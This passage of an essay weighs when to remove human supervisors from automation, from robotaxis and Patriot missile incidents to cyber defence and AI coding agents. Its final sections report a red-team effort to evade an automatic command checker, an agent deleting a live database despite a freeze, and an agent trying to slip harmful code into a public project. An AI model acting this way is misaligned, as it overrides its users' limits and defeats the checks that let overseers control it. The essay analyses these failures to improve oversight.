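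Silent running works well for functions that act briefly. A carmaker could put emergency-braking software in 10,000 customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, and record when it would have acted. If each car drives 10,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 3 million miles in 11 days. If the software would never have braked without cause in that time, the rate of false activations is probably below one per million miles. The method works less well for steering. If the software would have chosen a different lane from the driver, within a few seconds the car would have been somewhere else, but the surrounding traffic is responding to where the car actually is.

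In Denver, Waymo's staff sat behind the wheel from September 2025, and by August 2026 the cars were driving empty. The rule of three can help to decide how large each step of a rollout should be. If a fleet has covered 3 million miles without a serious crash, the rate is probably below one per million miles, so the next million miles should bring at most about one serious crash on average. If the company instead deploys enough cars to cover 30 million miles before anyone reviews the results, the same evidence is compatible with as many as 30 serious crashes.

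### How a safety operator distorts the record

When a safety operator takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Suppose a test fleet has two crashes and 100 interventions in a million miles. If one intervention in 20 prevented a crash, the cars would have had seven crashes on their own. If half did, they would have had 52. Developers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate how many prevented crashes, but the estimate depends on their assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

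Counting interventions, which California has made test companies report, does not solve the problem because cautious operators take over more often than relaxed ones. A company could improve its figures by telling its operators to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

In the IIHS data on crashes serious enough to report to the police, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 17 of 105 cases with no driver on board, but in only 4 of 53 with one. Operators may be preventing, and so hiding, some of the crashes their cars would otherwise cause. This is only suggestive, because the numbers are small enough that the gap could be chance, and the companies and cities also differed.

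The operator's presence also changes how the machine and the people around it behave. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking because an operator was there to brake, so the test miles could not be evidence about a car designed to drive alone. Other drivers and pedestrians may behave differently when they see someone in the driver's seat. Operators may also switch to manual before a difficult junction, so the software is never tested on it.

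To limit these distortions, a developer can freeze the design that it intends to run without an operator, remove every feature that relies on one, and have operators intervene only when harm is imminent. Because that last step makes the test riskier, it is better done on a closed track. Even then, the supervised record is mainly useful for finding faults. The first trustworthy estimate of how often the machine does harm on its own comes from limited service without an operator.

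### Functions that seldom act

Some functions act too rarely for statistics of this kind. Autoland succeeded in its one emergency use, which shows only that its failure rate is below 95 percent. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about one in 560 if the test dives resembled those in service.

Developers can still gather a good deal of evidence. An automatic landing is much the same task whether the pilot is ill or well, so a manufacturer can test it repeatedly with a healthy pilot on board. Every ordinary flight also tests whether a ground-avoidance system activates unnecessarily. The main thing left untested is the emergency itself, including whether the machine detects it.

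Laboratory tests can replace more real-world experience when the function is simpler. Kalra and Paddock contrast driving with curtain air bags, which engineers test for inflation time and capacity at different temperatures and then in laboratory crashes. Engineers can list the conditions an air bag will meet, which is not possible for a car on the road.

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Engineers instead measure how often each component fails and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Certification authorities check the calculation, the tests and the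 way the software was developed.

This reasoning can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Shared causes such as ice can make two channels fail together much more often than if their failures were independent. The analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, and component testing could not have exposed that mistake. An assessor should therefore list every assumption the calculation makes about people and independence, and check which ones have been tested.

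Developers of driverless cars make a similar argument, called a *safety case*, which sets out the hazards, the acceptable level of risk and the evidence that the system meets that level. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

### Monitoring after the person has gone

An organisation should start a new period of measurement when it removes the person, because otherwise it will not notice if the machine gets worse. Crash reports alone are not enough. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system that drives more miles has more opportunities to produce reportable events, so raw counts reflect the size of the fleet as well as the system's behaviour.

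American rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars but not the miles those cars drive. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate figures for supervised and driverless operation. They also want a single record for each crash, since they had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 incidents by hand. IIHS president David Harkey said in July 2026 that the current system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

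Software updates raise a harder problem, because miles driven by the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Koopman has therefore suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools data across versions, partly because smaller samples give less certain answers, and says it tests every major update before release. Both positions have merit. If a fleet drives 16 million miles without a death in the four weeks between two updates, that shows only that the new version's death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

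Injury crashes are common enough to monitor separately for each software version. At Waymo's present injury rate, the 16 million miles driven in four weeks would bring about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, an alarm set at 17 crashes would catch the change within that time about 85 percent of the time, and it would go off falsely in about one four-week period in 20. The alarm would still miss a fault that seldom hurts anyone. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is dangerous even if no child is nearby. Monitoring therefore also has to count violations and near misses.

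A company can also repeat the earlier stages of testing when an update changes how the machine perceives or decides. Evidence from the old version supports the new one only where someone has shown that its behaviour stayed the same.

The human benchmark also changes. American road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A machine that beat the drivers of 2026 might not beat those of 2036, whose cars will have better emergency braking.

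Finally, before removing the operator, the organisation should write down what would make it reverse the decision. The triggers might be an injury rate above a stated limit, a single accident of a kind the safety case had ruled out, or use outside the tested conditions. Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators schedule safety reviews from the start and change the requirements as evidence comes in.

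Putting a person back in the same role is not always a practical way to reverse automation. The old operators may have left or lost their skills, the vehicle may have no steering wheel, and a new supervisor may catch few of the machine's errors. Narrowing the operating envelope is often quicker and safer, as when Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued on city streets. If the plan depends on people taking over again, the organisation has to keep them in practice and test them while the machine is still working well.

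## Weapons, cyber defence and AI agents

Waymo's past mileage helps predict its future crashes because next year's traffic will be much like this year's and hardly anyone is trying to make its cars crash. Soldiers and computer-security teams face opponents who choose when to strike, with how many weapons and at which weakness. People who supervise AI agents often have no opponent, but an agent can propose actions faster than anyone can read them.

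### When someone else sets the pace

Suppose an enemy fires a missile that skims the sea towards a ship. The curve of the earth hides it until it is about 28 km away, so at 300 metres a second it arrives roughly 90 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it. If the ship must launch its interceptor at least 15 seconds before impact, the crew has 75 seconds to decide whether to fire. An officer who needs 15 seconds to check each target can check five missiles in that time, one after another.

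The enemy can defeat this arrangement by firing eight missiles instead of five, or by using a missile that flies at 900 metres a second, which leaves time to check only one. The officer works as fast as before, but the time available for each check now depends on the number and speed of the missiles the enemy buys.

Test results are also weaker evidence when a system faces an opponent. The rule of three works only if future cases resemble the tested ones. A system that misreads one input in 100,000 will seldom meet such an input by chance, but an attacker who finds one can present it every time. Armies also have to test against practice targets, because they rarely know exactly what the enemy will send.

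When one side removes people from its decisions, the other comes under pressure to do the same. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that if an adversary lets machines decide and act alone, a human review step can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Each side that removes people leaves the other less time to respond, even if both would rather keep people deciding. There may then be too little time for any person to act, but this does not limit the harm when the machine is wrong.

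### Missile defences that fire by themselves

Aegis, on US Navy ships, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' modes. In one mode, the system picks out threats and a person must order the shot (a consent rule). In another, it fires at anything that meets preset parameters unless a person halts it (a veto rule).

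In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, writes that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

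That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too complex and quick for a person to approve each step, and that crews who interfere too much would fail against a mass attack. But he objects that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the system does. He warned the Army in 1992 about relying on it.

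### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were loose enough to fit a jet coming in to land because they covered missiles of this type from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

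Other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

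The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was in the loop and had more time than most of the supervisors in the accidents described earlier, but it had little information that the software lacked.

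Commanders then added a check by putting the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker locked on to the aircraft after finding no missile.

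The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board knew the outcome and the crew had done what it was trained to do. The check was also badly designed, because a single order both prepared the launchers and released them to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

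Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The same two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties are about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. As with Petrov's satellite alarms, a small error rate produces a large share of false alarms when real attacks are rare.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have the skills to use it. The Army conceded in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of those skills atrophy. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a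 poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He wrote in 2017 that the Army now taught crews to question the system's classifications but had not lengthened their training by much.

After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule made the batteries almost useless against these missiles, which they had handled well until then. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came.

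A better division of work would treat ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles separately. There is a good case for letting the machine fire at ballistic missiles, because few friendly objects fall as steeply and as fast. The F/A-18 incident shows that the machine would still need a second sensor to confirm that the missile exists. A suspected anti-radiation missile is easier to confuse with a friendly jet, so a crew with access to the wider air picture has more to add.

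Giving people more say does not always prevent such disasters either. Kahn and colleagues report that the Navy's training for Aegis puts more weight on human decisions and warns sailors that parts of the system can fail. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military and descending.

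### What "human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to switch on an automatic mode, for how long and against what kinds of target.

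The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to counter in time. The exemption applies only if operators supervise the weapons and the targets are objects such as missiles.

The weakness is the vague word "appropriate". Hawley describes an older requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that developers claimed to meet with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. An assessor can make "appropriate" more precise by asking what the commander knew when switching the system on. In Kuwait, a commander who knew that friendly jets would be descending over the battery every night, sometimes with broken transponders, would have had reason to narrow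 the criteria. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

American policy may be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a longer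 version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Readers relying on Directive 3000.09 may therefore need to check which version is in force.

The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

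After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

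Even a written agreement would be hard to verify. Patriot crews change from the consent rule to the veto rule with a switch, so an inspector who counted every launcher would not learn which mode a crew would choose in a war. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day without examining them. An agreement about particular actions, such as a ban on automatic strikes on another country's territory, would be easier to judge afterwards, because the other side could at least see what had happened.

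### Speed and escalation

One argument against speed is that machines on opposing sides could react to one another and escalate a crisis before anyone understands it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

The crash began on an afternoon when traders were nervous and an investment firm started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the firm's selling program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

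At that point the exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Some buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a cent. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The selling program followed its instructions, and the danger came from how the programs responded to one another, which testing each one alone might not have revealed. The pause was also automatic, triggered by conditions that people had set in advance. A person could hardly have diagnosed the problem within those 15 seconds.

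The comparison with war is imperfect. A single exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once, and regulators could cancel trades, but no authority can pause two armies or undo a missile strike. The comparison therefore supports building limits into weapons beforehand, since there may be no way to stop the fighting once it starts.

The arguments from speed and escalation apply differently to interception and retaliation. Speed matters most when a missile is about to hit a ship, and shooting that missile down gives the enemy little new reason to attack. A strike on the base that launched it is much more likely to widen the war, and it can usually wait a few minutes. A navy can therefore automate interception and still require human approval for retaliation. Reliable interception may also give commanders more time to think, because they have less reason to fire first.

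Even with this division, an automatic defence can shoot down an airliner. A safeguard modelled on the five-second pause would return the system to the consent rule after a set number of shots. That number would be hard to choose. If it is too low, the enemy can use up the automatic shots with cheap decoys before sending the real missiles, but a high limit would not have prevented either Patriot incident, because each involved a single mistaken engagement.

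### Automated cyber defence

Security chiefs argued for removing people from cyber defence at the RSAC conference in San Francisco in March 2026. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, who runs a business that sells security products, as saying that human approval is "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, who buys such products, said that the controls her company relies on most are technical and automated. PayPal has already removed people from some defences where it has high confidence in the automation.

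The Cipher Brief article supports the same case with figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers. The tracker measures the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack that uses it.

| Average time from disclosure to first attack | When it fell to this level |
|---|---|
| One year | About 2021 |
| One month | 2025 |
| One week | 2026 |
| One day | 2026 |
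| One hour | Projected for late 2026 |
| One minute | Projected for 2028 |

These figures measure the time until the first attack anywhere, so any one organisation may have longer. Even so, a monthly repair schedule looks dangerous. If attacks begin a day after disclosure, an engineer can spend two hours testing a repair and still be in time. If they begin within an hour, software can shield or disconnect the vulnerable server at once, and the engineer can test the repair afterwards. This gives people more time, as a larger water tank does for a reactor crew.

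Automated defence can also do great damage without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An attacker could also deliberately trigger false alarms. If a company's software disconnects every computer that shows signs of a break-in, an intruder can fake those signs to shut down the company's network.

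Others at the conference thought that removing people was premature. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx said that many organisations lack the basic maturity to let AI control their security. An organisation without an accurate list of its own computers, for example, cannot know which ones software may safely disconnect. David Boda, the security chief at Nationwide Building Society, would not let an agent lead the defence yet but expects to prepare for it, because criminals will use the technology too.

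Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed logging an AI's decisions, having people judge whether they would have decided the same way, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100 percent. This resembles running a system silently beside a person, and 300 agreements in a row would put the rate of disagreement below 1 percent. However, the person and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The agreement rate also comes from ordinary operation, when an opponent may not yet be trying to deceive the system. People who see the AI's answer before forming their own will agree too readily, so they should decide first.

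Strong evidence shows that machines can do much of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs had to find and repair software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired most of those. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11.

Ghanem, a security researcher, proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed, instead of people approving each step of such work. People should be able to reverse these actions quickly enough to prevent serious harm. Any other action waits for approval or, if it cannot wait, is unavailable to the machine. The table applies the idea to four actions.

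| Action | Can it wait for a person? | Can people undo it? | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down a flood of login attempts | No | Yes, at once | Machine acts, person reviews later |
| Disconnect a laptop that is sending out files | No | Yes, within minutes | Machine acts, person reviews later |
| Disconnect a hospital's patient records | Sometimes | Yes, but patients may come to harm first | Person decides, using a prepared plan |
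| Erase a server's data | Usually | Only from a backup | Machine has no permission |

The hospital is the hardest case. If an intruder is already destroying the records, waiting for a person to decide could be worse than disconnecting them. Keeping a separate read-only copy for doctors to use during a disconnection would make an automatic response much safer.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in a session to search files, install packages or delete old data. Many agents ask the user to approve commands that could do harm. This is meant to keep the user in the loop, but people approve almost everything.

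Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of its requests to run commands. That alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An AI model that checks commands automatically blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

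The testers became less careful during a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's radar watchers also got worse over time, but the testers had to answer every request, so requiring a response did not keep them alert.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Even so, a sixfold difference is too large to dismiss, and users protecting their own files would have to do far better than the testers to match the automatic check.

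The check performed less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 occasions when the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop roughly eight of them and 40 harmless ones, while a reviewer like those in the study would stop one or two dangerous ones. After a needless block the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so the extra blocks are worth accepting.

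Attackers can look for the check's weak points. Apollo Research, a British safety company, designed attacks to get past it, and the check missed 12 percent before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. At the 7 percent rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 77 percent of the time. The agent asks for the user's approval after three blocks in a row. An attacker with only three tries would succeed at least once about 20 percent of the time, but the user must then catch any later attacks.

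A check built from a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. If it misses 10 percent of the planted errors but 40 percent of the agent's, testing it only on planted errors would understate its miss rate on the agent's errors by a factor of four. Anthropic reduces one such risk by withholding the agent's explanations from the check, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway it.

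Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude from approval fatigue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps from plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. As they hand over more of the work, they lose the skill needed to judge it. Developers may then treat hasty approvals as signs of success when they train the next version, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

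The strength of the evidence varies by step. Anthropic's testers support the claim that attention fades within a session. The claim that skills fade over months rests largely on research into other uses of AI, where results can be mixed, as in the colonoscopy studies. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and cite related findings that people prefer AI systems that agree with them.

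They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Better interfaces might also help, though Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can accept a wrong explanation as readily as a wrong command.

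Proposed remedies include planting known errors to test reviewers, rotating staff, enforcing breaks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Another is to reserve human attention for fewer, more important decisions. No experiment has yet shown that a reviewer supported in these ways would catch as many dangerous commands as the automatic check. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

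People engage more with an agent's plans than with its individual requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans and 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but users can at least judge whether a plan is what they wanted. Reviewing a plan is a weaker safeguard against a harmful command later on, because users may trust the agent to follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan described.

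### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can restrict what an AI agent can do, so that most of its mistakes do little harm and nobody has to approve each step. The developer can give the agent a copy of the data to work on, let it read but not delete, cap its spending and limit it to listed websites. People then decide whether its work can leave this protected area, for example whether new software goes to customers.

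If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 67 minutes, and none is long enough to find a subtle mistake. If only four actions leave the protected area and the person reviews only those, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in 20.

Limits on what an agent can do also hold when an instruction fails to stop it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The platform's operator responded by separating live data from the data that agents work on, making deleted data easier to restore, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

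Limits on AI agents take effort to maintain. Anthropic's engineers found that isolating an agent is safe but that each new ability has to be configured separately. People will remove limits that are a nuisance, much as pilots would have switched off an intrusive Auto GCAS. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent began with the permission checks turned off.

Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic (2026) assessed four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which allowed internet access, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concluded that in several cases the narrow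 margin of safety depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

That reviewer was in a much better position than Anthropic's testers. The code came from a stranger, which was a reason for suspicion, and the reviewer could refuse it without interrupting their own work. An organisation can give its reviewers the same advantages by placing them at the edge of the protected area, where few requests arrive and each can wait. It should also test the boundary from outside by trying a connection that the limits should block, before the agent starts work and again whenever someone changes the configuration.
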